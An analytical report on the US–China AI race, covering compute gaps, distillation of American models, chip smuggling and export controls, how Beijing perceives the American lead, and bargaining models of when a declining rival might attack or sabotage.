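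Individual data centres show a similar imbalance. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the chips could draw, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. The site's substation and backup generators suggested a similar figure for power. Comparing two sites doesn't give a national ratio, since either country could spread its chips over more sites.

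### What the compute advantage is worth in months

IFP used past progress to estimate that its compute ratio of 16 to 1 should give a lead of about 13 months. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. At that rate, a ratio of 7 to 1 would give a lead of about nine months, and 50 to 1 about eighteen. The dispute over ratios therefore matters less than their range suggests, but any ratio above about 4 to 1 implies a longer lead than the six and a half months IFP says the United States actually has.

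IFP attributes the missing six and a half months to distillation. By its figures, this copying helps Chinese companies about as much as having four times as many chips. ChinaTalk adds IFP's figure to the measured gap of six or seven months and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work.

This is a rough estimate. Nobody has observed a Chinese AI industry cut off from American models, so IFP had to calibrate its figure on a few pieces of evidence, such as experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model. Some of the missing months could have another cause, most obviously efficiency, since a shortage of chips gives Chinese engineers a strong reason to use compute more efficiently. ChinaTalk doubts that this explains much. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also takes compute, and according to Epoch AI, Anthropic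 alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. American companies can also adopt any efficient method that a Chinese company publishes.

### How distillation works

An American developer uses a lot of compute on trial and error before its model reliably solves hard problems. A follower can skip much of this through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers. To collect those answers, the follower opens many accounts, often under false names, or buys access from resellers who route requests through other countries. It still needs a fair amount of its own compute for the training.

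In February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese companies of conducting about 16 million exchanges with its models for this purpose, 13 million of them by MiniMax. In September it attributed more than 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba alone. Both campaigns concentrated on programming, including long tasks that a model carries out by itself.

Some of the accusations are hard to prove. The White House's science adviser said that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from Fable 5 but, as the blogger ignacyr notes, gave the public no evidence. Moonshot replied that 37 days was too short to train a leading model. That is a good argument against Moonshot having built the whole model from Fable's answers, but Moonshot could still have used those answers late in training, or used answers from earlier Claude models.

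The steadiness of the gap is also indirect evidence. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025 because each release follows a few months of copying. The institute campaigns for a harder line on China, and the gap would also stay constant if the two industries improved independently at the same speed. The copying explanation is more convincing if American companies have sped up and the gap has not grown.

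American companies now have better defences against copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' reasoning and blocking suspicious requests has cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says the rate at which its testers could recover hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. But researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models learned well from the reconstructions.

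Programming ability is particularly hard to protect from copying. When a model writes software, it usually edits files and runs tests on the customer's own computer, so the customer sees every action even if the reasoning stays hidden. A Chinese developer can train its own model on those actions, then have it practise on tasks that automatic tests can check. This affects the size of the lead because AI research is largely programming, so a follower that copies programming ability also gains some ability to speed up its own research. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives a similar warning and notes that MiniMax says its M2.7 model helped to train itself.

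### Other ways to follow

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", a cycling term for riding close behind another rider to save effort. Distillation is one form of it. Developers also buy specialised data and simulated tasks for their models to practise on, and sellers charge much less for these a few months after the leading companies get them. A follower can also avoid dead ends, because American releases show which methods work. American researchers publish some of their ideas and accidentally reveal others in conversation, and spies may steal the rest.

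Theft of a model's weights would have a more sudden effect, because the thief would have the leader's model without training anything. But the thief would need enough chips to run it on a useful scale, and the leader would move ahead again with its next model unless the thief could use the stolen one to improve faster. Published techniques help for longer, since a company can apply them to every later model.

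### Rented and smuggled chips

Renting chips in foreign data centres, which American rules long allowed, is the main way Chinese companies have got around export controls. According to 80,000 Hours, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. Tencent has rented chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway.

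Smuggled chips are harder to count, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. The Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites newer figures from IFP, in which smuggled chips make up about a fifth of China's supply and rented chips nearly a quarter.

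If these channels supply over two-fifths of China's compute, closing them could do serious damage. The tighter American rules on renting already seem to have had some effect. Tencent's president has said it will train its models more slowly, and the head of Alibaba thinks its shortage of computing power may worsen over the next two years. Both companies have large stocks of Nvidia chips, as does ByteDance, so smaller companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are likely to suffer more. These smaller companies make no profit and need to keep releasing new models to raise money.

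The controls may still take a while to affect the best models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that they affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run. A company can reserve its best chips for one important model and go without them elsewhere. Middlemen may also find new places to rent chips, such as Japan or Kazakhstan. American policy could also reverse the controls' effect. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in one year would give it more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

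### What a doubling of American speed would do to the gap

Suppose the United States starts seven months ahead and then doubles its speed, while China continues at the old speed. An "old-pace month" is the amount of progress either country used to make in one month. After a year, the United States has made 24 old-pace months of progress and China 12, so the gap has grown from seven old-pace months to 19.

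Yet China is only 9.5 calendar months behind, because it has just reached the level that the United States reached two and a half months into the year. By then the Americans had made five months' worth of progress at the old pace, on top of their original seven-month lead. The 19-month figure is also correct, but it measures how long China would need, at its old speed, to reach the present American level.

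Suppose instead that China copies everything the United States does after a fixed delay of seven months. China stays seven calendar months behind, but the United States now achieves twice as much in that time as it used to, so the gap soon equals 14 months of progress at the old pace.

| Months since the United States doubled its speed | Gap if China keeps its old speed | Gap if China copies with a seven-month delay |
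|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 calendar months, 7 old-pace months | 7 calendar months, 7 old-pace months |
| 7 | 7 calendar months, 14 old-pace months | 7 calendar months, 14 old-pace months |
| 12 | 9.5 calendar months, 19 old-pace months | 7 calendar months, 14 old-pace months |
| 24 | 15.5 calendar months, 31 old-pace months | 7 calendar months, 14 old-pace months |

The calendar gap doesn't change in either case for the first seven months, because China is still passing through levels the United States reached before speeding up. Published estimates mostly measure the calendar gap, so they could miss a doubling of American speed during those months.

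METR dates Anthropic's acceleration to October 2025. If the whole American industry had doubled its speed then and China had not sped up, Chinese models would have been about ten months behind by November 2026. If American developers had instead sped up by a factor of 1.4, METR's lower figure for all developers, Chinese models would have been nearly nine months behind. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. This smaller gap suggests that Chinese developers have sped up too, through copying or their own efforts, but the margins of error are too large to rule out that American progress sped up by 40 percent and Chinese progress did not speed up.

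China will probably fall between the two cases. Its developers also report that AI speeds up their research, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says that they use American models as research tools as well as copying them. But they cannot query a model that an American company keeps to itself. If American companies do more of their research with unreleased models, the copying delay will grow, and Chinese developers will also have fewer chips to test the ideas that AI helps them produce. This is the most plausible way for faster American research to produce a lead of well over a year.

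### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published two scenarios for the contest in May 2026. In the first, American officials stop most chip smuggling and foreign chip rental, restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and act against distillation. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and the lead is growing. When American companies release a major new model that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second scenario, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China uses them more quickly in its economy and armed forces, and sells cheap AI services around the world.

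Anthropic has a direct interest in the policies it recommends because it competes with Chinese companies for customers and they copy its models. In its scenarios, the outcome depends almost entirely on American policy, with little allowance for a Chinese breakthrough in chipmaking, which Anthropic considers unlikely, or for a decision by American companies to slow down. The scenarios have no probabilities attached and are best read as an argument for certain policies.

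Part of Anthropic's projected range for the lead is still plausible. ChinaTalk's estimate of 13 to 14 months without any copying is near the bottom of that range. To reach that lead only by preventing copying, the United States would have to stop almost all of it, including forms that no law can easily prevent, such as learning from published research. A lead of 24 months would also require either a much larger advantage in compute or research done by AI that speeds up American companies but not Chinese ones. Anthropic expects both, since more compute allows more experiments and better models increasingly do the research themselves.

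The Commerce Department has since tightened the rules on renting chips, and American companies have made distillation harder, which are some of the measures Anthropic asked for. If Anthropic's reasoning is right, the calendar gap should rise clearly above its seven-month average during 2027. A gap still near seven months would mean that Chinese developers had found other ways to keep up.

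## How the Chinese government reads the American lead

Chinese officials and the experts who advise them mostly accept that American developers lead in frontier AI, although state media describe the gap as small and shrinking. The leadership shows little sign of expecting superhuman AI within a few years, so the forecasts that alarm some Americans probably worry it less. But during 2026 officials became more concerned about what existing American models could do. In September the minister of state security warned that hostile use of AI could threaten Communist Party rule.

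### What public sources show about private beliefs

Foreign analysts can't read the AI briefings that go to Xi Jinping and the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. They have to infer what leaders believe from state media, official plans, scholars' papers and the government's actions.

State media show what the Party wants a particular audience to think. In mid-September 2026, Chinese newspapers and diplomats were telling foreigners that American warnings about AI were exaggerated. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published his own long warning about AI in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the country's internet regulator. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) describes it as the most senior and detailed account so far of how the government sees AI's security risks. Chen wrote in Chinese and called for tighter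 Party control, so the essay is probably a better guide to internal worries than editorials in English. But his agency gains influence when the Party feels threatened, so he may have a reason to exaggerate the risks.

It is easy to read too much into articles in PLA Daily, the army's newspaper. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* appeared there in January 2025, on page 7, in a section for military debate. Its translator notes that editors check the newspaper's contents against military and Party positions. The article's argument about how AGI would change warfare was therefore acceptable to the army's leaders, but they may not have agreed with it.

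Official plans are stronger evidence because they direct money and careers. One participant in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, points out that officials' promotion criteria usually follow the priorities in five-year plans. But planners can include a phrase just to keep an option open or to please a group of scientists, so a single mention of a technology is weak evidence of what Xi expects from it.

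Scholars' papers show which ideas are circulating near the government, and a few scholars have direct access to it. Qian reports in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, with Xi in the chair. Qian also finds that the latest Five-Year Plan's language on groups of AI agents, and on developing general and specialised models together, closely resembles what two leading AI scientists said in 2024 and 2025. Leaders had evidently heard these scientists' ideas, but they may not share their expectations about AGI.

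### How far behind Beijing thinks it is

China Daily, the Party's main English-language newspaper, reported on 9 October that Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American models to about 3 percent, the smallest on record. The figure in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) came from Bloomberg Intelligence, which had measured 9 percent in May. The article also quoted Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, as saying that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. Most other estimates from 2026 are between four and nine months.

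The same article celebrated China's progress but also quoted experts who were fairly frank about its weaknesses. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of a state research academy, said that Chinese models were comparable with foreign ones in basic abilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and tool use. Yu added that Chinese AI chips often run on incompatible software, so developers waste time adapting their models. Tang Jie, who had warned in January that the gap might be widening, said China still needed to catch up in advanced chips and fundamental AI architecture, and to produce more breakthroughs of its own.

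Chinese defence experts have also written openly about their own side's difficulties. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, drew on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 in which officers, engineers and academics described obstacles to using AI in the armed forces. Chen also assumed in the essay that other countries were ahead. Chen warned that countries with an advantage in AI might cite national security to restrict technology and "monopolize" industry standards, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026).

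Chinese analysts dispute how much the American lead matters. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". Three research assistants at Fudan University in Shanghai examined this claim in *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). They accepted that private investment in AI was about 23 times as high in the United States as in China, but also cited the 2.7 percent gap from Stanford's report. In their view, Washington's real fear is that China will be the first to use AI on a large scale throughout its economy.

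They also took Bessent's remarks as the first public American admission that China was a peer, although he had said in the same period that the Chinese were "substantially behind us". An American official who stresses the lead to gain leverage may therefore leave even well-informed Chinese readers thinking that the lead is small or irrelevant.

### Whether Beijing expects superhuman AI soon

Chan (2026) argued in April that Chinese policymakers want wide use of AI, not AGI, citing AI Plus, a programme that the State Council, China's cabinet, set out in August 2025. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) lists the programme's six areas as science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) reports a similar account from a Chinese AI expert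 at a meeting in Tokyo, who said that some people in China are interested in AGI but that the idea doesn't drive Party policy.

Chan compares a Chinese effort to become self-sufficient in chips to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. But self-sufficiency will take years, so the effort suits a government that expects a long contest.

China's lower spending on AI is harder to interpret, because officials could either doubt the forecasts of superhuman AI in 2027 or be unable to act on them. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. A government that believed the forecasts would presumably try to close some of that gap, but Chinese companies also spend less because they have less capital and can't buy the best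 chips.

Beijing has been cautious even about American chips that it could buy. The Fudan researchers cite a Reuters report from May that the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. Nvidia had delivered none by the time they wrote, which they blame partly on American conditions. The US government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would pass through the United States for testing, which made Chinese officials fear tampering. The researchers add that China is unlikely to build critical infrastructure on a foreign supply that it considers unreliable.

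If the Chinese government had expected the next two years to decide the contest, it would have had a strong reason to take the chips anyway. Its hesitation suggests that it expected the contest to last longer, although officials who seriously feared hidden back doors might have refused the chips whatever their timeline.

#### The dispute over the word "AGI"

Part of the disagreement about China's aims comes from translation. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI, and the government's 2017 AI plan could be read in the second sense. The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 uses the term again, calling on the country to explore ways to develop *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Qian argues that here it must mean AGI, because the same passage lists general-purpose models separately. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at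 center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

The commitment is still modest. Qian calls the government "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". Planners left AGI out of the plan's executive summary, and the Caixin commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) describes the plan's tone on AI as remarkably subdued.

Others think AGI was already a priority before the new plan. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the Party sees advanced AI research and wide use of AI as two halves of one strategy. It cites Xi's 2018 call for scientists to explore the frontiers of AI and his 2025 instruction to the Politburo to seize the advantage. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* also counts the national government among those pursuing AGI.

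Much of the Jamestown argument depends on reading broader terms as references to AGI, and the article acknowledges that Xi's 2018 speech did not mention AGI by name. Its evidence from local government is better. In 2023 the city of Beijing promised to explore new paths towards AGI, and national planners used almost the same words three years later. AGI has therefore gone from a municipal aim to a national one, but officials have still committed only to exploring it.

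#### A different route to AGI

Many Chinese scientists also disagree with American companies about how to reach AGI. The short American forecasts rely on recursive self-improvement in software, but Qian finds that Chinese researchers more often expect human-level intelligence to require a body. They think a robot would predict how the world will respond to its actions, act, and learn from the result. This loop takes much longer than one that runs entirely in software. Someone who holds this view could accept METR's finding that Anthropic has doubled its pace and still not expect AGI in 2027.

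The belief is also convenient for China, which has many factories and few advanced chips. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calls the argument self-serving, and Qian agrees that the shortage of compute encourages it. Chinese scientists may still hold the belief sincerely, and some have worked on robots for decades.

Chinese developers can also pursue recursive self-improvement without calling it that. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported in 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Neither called this recursive self-improvement, and the institute presented its work partly as a contribution to AI Plus. Qian concludes that analysts should follow what Chinese developers can do and pay less attention to how often officials mention AGI.

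### How official views changed during 2026

Over the year, officials changed what they said publicly about AI's dangers more than what they said about AGI. In January Xi told ministers that AI was an "epoch-making" transformation, but compared it to the early internet, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI* (2026). The comparison suggests great economic change without machines that outperform people at everything. The mention of AGI came later, in March.

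By September, Chen was citing the American models Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new threats to China's networks. Chen wrote that some countries could now quickly find large numbers of software flaws and automatically link them into attacks, according to Vanguardia's *El jefe de los servicios de inteligencia chinos advierte*. American companies had already demonstrated such abilities, so Chen had reason for alarm without any forecast of superhuman AI.

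Chinese regulators share some of the American concern about losing control of AI. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China's national standards agency and internet regulator want AI development monitored because it may go beyond human control. However, they could hold this concern without expecting AGI soon.

The government has also started to guard China's own models more closely. Hsu of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, writes that officials reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to advanced models, including unreleased ones. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says that company leaders at a conference in Shanghai in July had said the government was not pressing them to close their models. The export rules proposed in October suggest that official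 policy was moving faster than the companies admitted or knew.

None of this shows that the Chinese leadership has adopted the short American timelines, but it still could. Qian quotes the American policy analyst Dean Ball, who worries that adopting them late would be more dangerous than adopting them early, because latecomers have to do more to catch up. If the government forced several companies to pool their compute, or accepted American chips on terms it now resists, that would be better evidence of a change of view than another mention of AGI in a plan.

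### Security threat or economic handicap

Chinese ministries describe the American lead differently, partly because they have different jobs. The Commerce Ministry treats it as unfair competition. On 9 September, the day after American agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation, its spokesperson said the United States was pursuing technological hegemony and a monopoly on computing power. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

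State media responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown in much the same way. China Daily said that Amodei and his supporters wanted to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. Global Times, another state newspaper, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). These statements present American warnings as a way of holding China back. They show no sign of fear that the United States might use superior AI to dominate China.

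Chen does express fear in the essay, describing AI as "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and warning of mass espionage, attacks on critical infrastructure and fake videos that spread political rumours. Kyle Chan told reporters that officials fear, for example, that a fake announcement by Xi could spread before anyone can correct it. Chen also thinks that whoever uses AI to see, judge and strike more precisely will take the initiative in war.

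Chen describes a stronger adversary with better tools for spying, hacking and propaganda, but does not suggest that AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, such as the ability to disarm China or dictate to it. Chen does say that hostile use of AI could directly threaten China's political and institutional security, which in Party language means the Party's hold on power. A Chinese security official regards a propaganda campaign as a threat to the survival of the state, even if an American might regard it as a nuisance. Beijing could therefore see AI much weaker than the systems in American forecasts as an existential threat.

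Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, concludes from Chen's essay that China sees foreign models as an active threat and treats AI safety as a matter of rivalry. Chinese scholars who write for foreigners tend to stress shared dangers. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a race makes both governments read defensive steps as aggressive ones. Xiao Qian also warns that officials could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. The Fudan researchers think that both governments want to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. These arguments are reasonable, but these scholars are arguing for cooperation, and Chen's essay is probably closer to how the security services think.

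### What Chinese military researchers made of AlphaGo

How threatening a lead looks also depends on who Beijing thinks controls it. Patell and Guest's AlphaGo example comes from a 2025 Columbia University doctoral dissertation by W. Xiao on how Chinese military researchers wrote about Google DeepMind's Go program. These researchers consistently saw private companies' capabilities as an extension of the American state's, even though DeepMind was based in London and its program played a board game.

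The Chinese military also drew lessons from AlphaGo. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, wrote that its response left unclear how far China would keep humans in control of future weapons. She thought AI might take on a larger role in command.

The AlphaGo study covers military researchers, whose job is to look for foreign threats, so it can't show what Xi or the Politburo believed. But Chen's essay lists two companies' products among the dangers China faces from hostile foreigners, which suggests that people at the top of the security services think the same way.

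The belief is also more accurate now than it was in AlphaGo's day. American officials test models before release, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department decided which foreigners could use Anthropic's models. Companies can still refuse some government requests, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows. But a cautious Chinese analyst might assume that Washington could obtain any important new capability in a crisis.

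### What Beijing cannot see

Chinese developers can test any American model they can access as customers, but not the ones that American companies keep to themselves. American officials know more about those. In May Bessent told CNBC that the next models from Google and OpenAI would bring a sudden jump in ability, and that the government was consulting both companies about when to release them. The Fudan researchers called the remark a rare disclosure. Beijing could learn from it that stronger models existed, but very little about what they could do.

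On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, each had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. According to *Anthropic和OpenAI罕见联合声明 共促密码学安全升级* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal China.com, the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies told the US government as soon as they found the flaws, and discussed with officials what to publish and when. They said that the flaws pose no direct threat to the public and don't affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

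The companies are withholding their methods and the dates of the discoveries. Without the dates, Chinese intelligence can't tell how long American officials have known about weaknesses that may also affect Chinese networks, or whether they had time to exploit them. There is no public evidence that they exploited them. Telling the public was somewhat reassuring, since a government that mainly wanted to use the flaws would have preferred silence. Still, private companies made a discovery of great security value and the American state heard about it first, as the military researchers who studied AlphaGo would have expected.

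*OpenAI与Anthropic发现密码体系缺陷 呼吁后量子密码迁移* (2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing but could not share all the details. According to the same report, the Chinese company MiniMax says its latest internal model found several unknown flaws in cryptographic designs and turned attacks that had existed only in theory into ones that take seconds or minutes. American officials probably can't check this claim any more easily than Chinese officials can check Anthropic's discovery.

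Each government may therefore know about its own country's unreleased models but only the other's public ones, which can distort its view of the gap. Suppose the best public Chinese model is seven months behind the best public American one. Suppose also that Chinese companies' unreleased models are two months ahead of their public ones, and American companies' unreleased models are four months ahead of theirs. The real gap is then nine months (7 + 4 − 2). Beijing would see a gap of five months if it compared unreleased Chinese models with public American ones, and Washington would see eleven if it compared unreleased American models with public Chinese ones.

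This example assumes that neither government accounts for what the other is hiding. A Chinese official who does has to guess, and could guess far more than four months. Before December, that official could suppose that hidden American models were only somewhat better than the public ones at familiar tasks. That is harder to believe now that two companies have used hidden models to find flaws in encryption that much of the world relies on.

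## When a rival would attack or sabotage rather than wait

A Chinese government that expected American AI to leave it permanently weaker could bomb American data centres, quietly sabotage them, or wait. Political scientists have a good explanation for why a state in that position might attack even when both sides would prefer a deal, but it applies only if the state expects a large, fast change in power and can bear the consequences of attacking. American nuclear weapons make open war too dangerous for China under most assumptions, but sabotage is much less dangerous and harder to rule out.

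### Why a deal can fail

Because war destroys lives and wealth, two governments that agree about who would probably win would both be better off dividing what they are disputing in line with those odds. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, found two main reasons why rational governments can still fail to do this. They may hide or exaggerate their strength and their willingness to fight, so that each misjudges what the other would accept. They may also understand each other perfectly but face a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because the side that will be stronger later cannot bind itself to keep it. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the rising state would like to give a guarantee and the declining state would like to accept one, but both know it will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

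In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. German leaders in 1914 watched Russia's military power grow and worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, where it could destabilise their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise moderation, but nobody could have enforced the promise. By the same reasoning, China's leaders might find a large American lead intolerable if they expected worse terms on Taiwan, trade or technology, from this president or a later one, even if they were sure that the United States would never invade.

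Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism explains several kinds of conflict, including surprise attacks and disputes over strategic territory. In each case, the shift in power has to be large and rapid compared with what war would destroy. If power shifts slowly, the two sides can make a series of small adjustments, each of which both prefer to fighting.

### A two-period model

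A simple model shows how large the shift in power has to be for the rival to attack. In each of two periods, a leader and a rival divide a pie of size 1, which stands for everything they compete over. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes both pies. The rival wins a war now with probability p, but its chance falls to p − Δ in the second period because the leader is growing stronger. The rival values a later pie at δ times a present one and loses c by fighting. Attacking now is therefore worth p(1 + δ) − c to the rival.

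If the rival waits, the most the leader can give it in the first period is the whole pie, worth 1. In the second period the leader will concede only what the rival could get by fighting then, which is p − Δ − c, or nothing if that number is negative. The rival attacks if

p(1 + δ) − c > 1 + δ · max(0, p − Δ − c)

With p = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, the results are:

| Shift in power (Δ) | Cost of war (c) | Value of attacking now | Best peaceful deal | Does the rival attack? |
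|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.04 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.04 | 1.18 | No |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 | 1.00 | No |

The rival switches from waiting to attacking when the shift exceeds about 0.46. At a shift of 0.5, it expects to get nothing later, so it attacks even if the leader offers it everything now. At 0.3, it keeps enough bargaining power to make waiting worthwhile.

A cost of 1 means that the rival loses the value of a whole pie by going to war, which is a modest way to represent the risk of nuclear retaliation. The rival is then never better off fighting, because even certain victory would be worth only 1.9 − 1 = 0.9, less than the leader can offer.

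These results depend on who sets the terms in the second period. As in Fearon, the model lets the leader take everything the rival could not win by fighting. Powell assumes that the leader can credibly promise more, up to the point where the leader would rather fight. If war also reduces the leader's payoff by 0.1, then after a shift of 0.5 the leader expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from fighting, so it can credibly leave the rival 0.2. Peace is then worth 1.18 to the rival, so it doesn't attack.

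The length of the contest matters even more. Fearon's own model has no last period, so the rival loses far more from a permanent decline. With the numbers in the first row of the table, a shift of about 0.05 would then be enough to make it attack. However, a tenth of one pie is a very small loss when the pies keep coming forever. Powell instead assumes that war destroys a fraction d of every pie, and finds that very patient states fight if Δ(1 − d) > d. A shift of just over 0.11 is therefore enough to cause a war that destroys a tenth of every pie, but no shift is large enough if war destroys half or more.

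Patell and Guest note that a rival might expect an American advantage to be temporary, because the rival would eventually catch up or become stronger in some other way. An attack would then be less attractive than in Fearon's version, where the advantage lasts forever.

All these versions concern whether any deal could prevent an attack, but a real leader may not offer that deal. It will usually try to concede as little as possible, and may concede too little if it underestimates how desperate the rival is.

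### Whether the rival can see the shift coming

These models assume that both states know exactly how far power will shift, but real governments have to guess. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and finds that commitment problems still cause war, but less often than the standard models predict. This uncertainty probably makes China less likely to attack over AI. A government that judged the future by the present gap of about seven months would expect a modest shift, and the dates in American forecasts of a much larger one have moved by years within a few months.

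Secrecy can make a rival more likely to attack. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts in power result from military investments that states choose to make. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, the state knows they would attack before it paid off, so it doesn't invest and peace prevails. If the state can hide the investment, it may try to finish a weapon before rivals find out. Rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is building one.

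Outsiders can observe some of a country's frontier AI development. Satellites can find large data centres, and companies announce how much they spend. But outsiders can't see unreleased models or measure how much AI speeds up a company's research, and the same chips can serve customers or train new models. A Chinese analyst could therefore know roughly how much compute Anthropic has without knowing whether the company is six months or three years from a superhuman AI researcher.

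Specialists disagree about whether a faster race would make this uncertainty more dangerous. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states misjudge one another's abilities, so a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that competition at that speed leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, and the evidence on openness from 2026 is discouraging. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence about its pace, and both Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their work on encryption.

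### The American debate over China's bomb

In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme to stop a rival from becoming stronger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites this as a precedent for what governments might do about AI.

President Kennedy saw a Chinese nuclear bomb as a grave danger, and in 1963 military planners listed options that included sabotage, a blockade and air strikes. That July, Kennedy had the American negotiator at the nuclear test ban talks in Moscow ask whether the Soviet Union would help to stop China or accept American action. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest. On 15 September 1964, President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, preferring to let China test a bomb. They remained open to joint action with the Soviet Union,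 and to striking the nuclear sites if war broke out for some other reason. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

State Department analysts concluded that a small Chinese nuclear arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. In the model's terms, they expected Δ, the shift in power, to be small and c, the harm from attacking, to be large. American intelligence also couldn't be sure of finding every important site, so even a successful strike might only have delayed the programme.

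In 1964, China had no nuclear weapons and was far weaker than the United States. If China attacked American AI projects today, it would be the weaker side attacking a nuclear power, which makes restraint more likely than it was then. But Johnson's advisers thought a Chinese bomb would change fairly little, so the case can't show what leaders would do if they thought a rival was about to gain permanent control over them.

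### Whether an AI lead could be decisive

How much a rival government would risk to stop American AI depends on whether the technology could give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. Coates, an analyst whom Patell and Guest cite, thinks technical obstacles make such an advantage unlikely.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who studies nuclear deterrence with Nikita Lalwani, told 80,000 Hours that nuclear weapons are a key check on what a technologically superior state can impose on others. To remove that check, the United States would have to destroy almost all of China's nuclear weapons before China could launch them, or intercept those that survived. Rodriguez, the interviewer, summarised the pair's view that even a 95 percent effective first strike would be an enormous gamble. Against an arsenal of 600 warheads, such a strike would leave 30,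 enough to destroy many cities.

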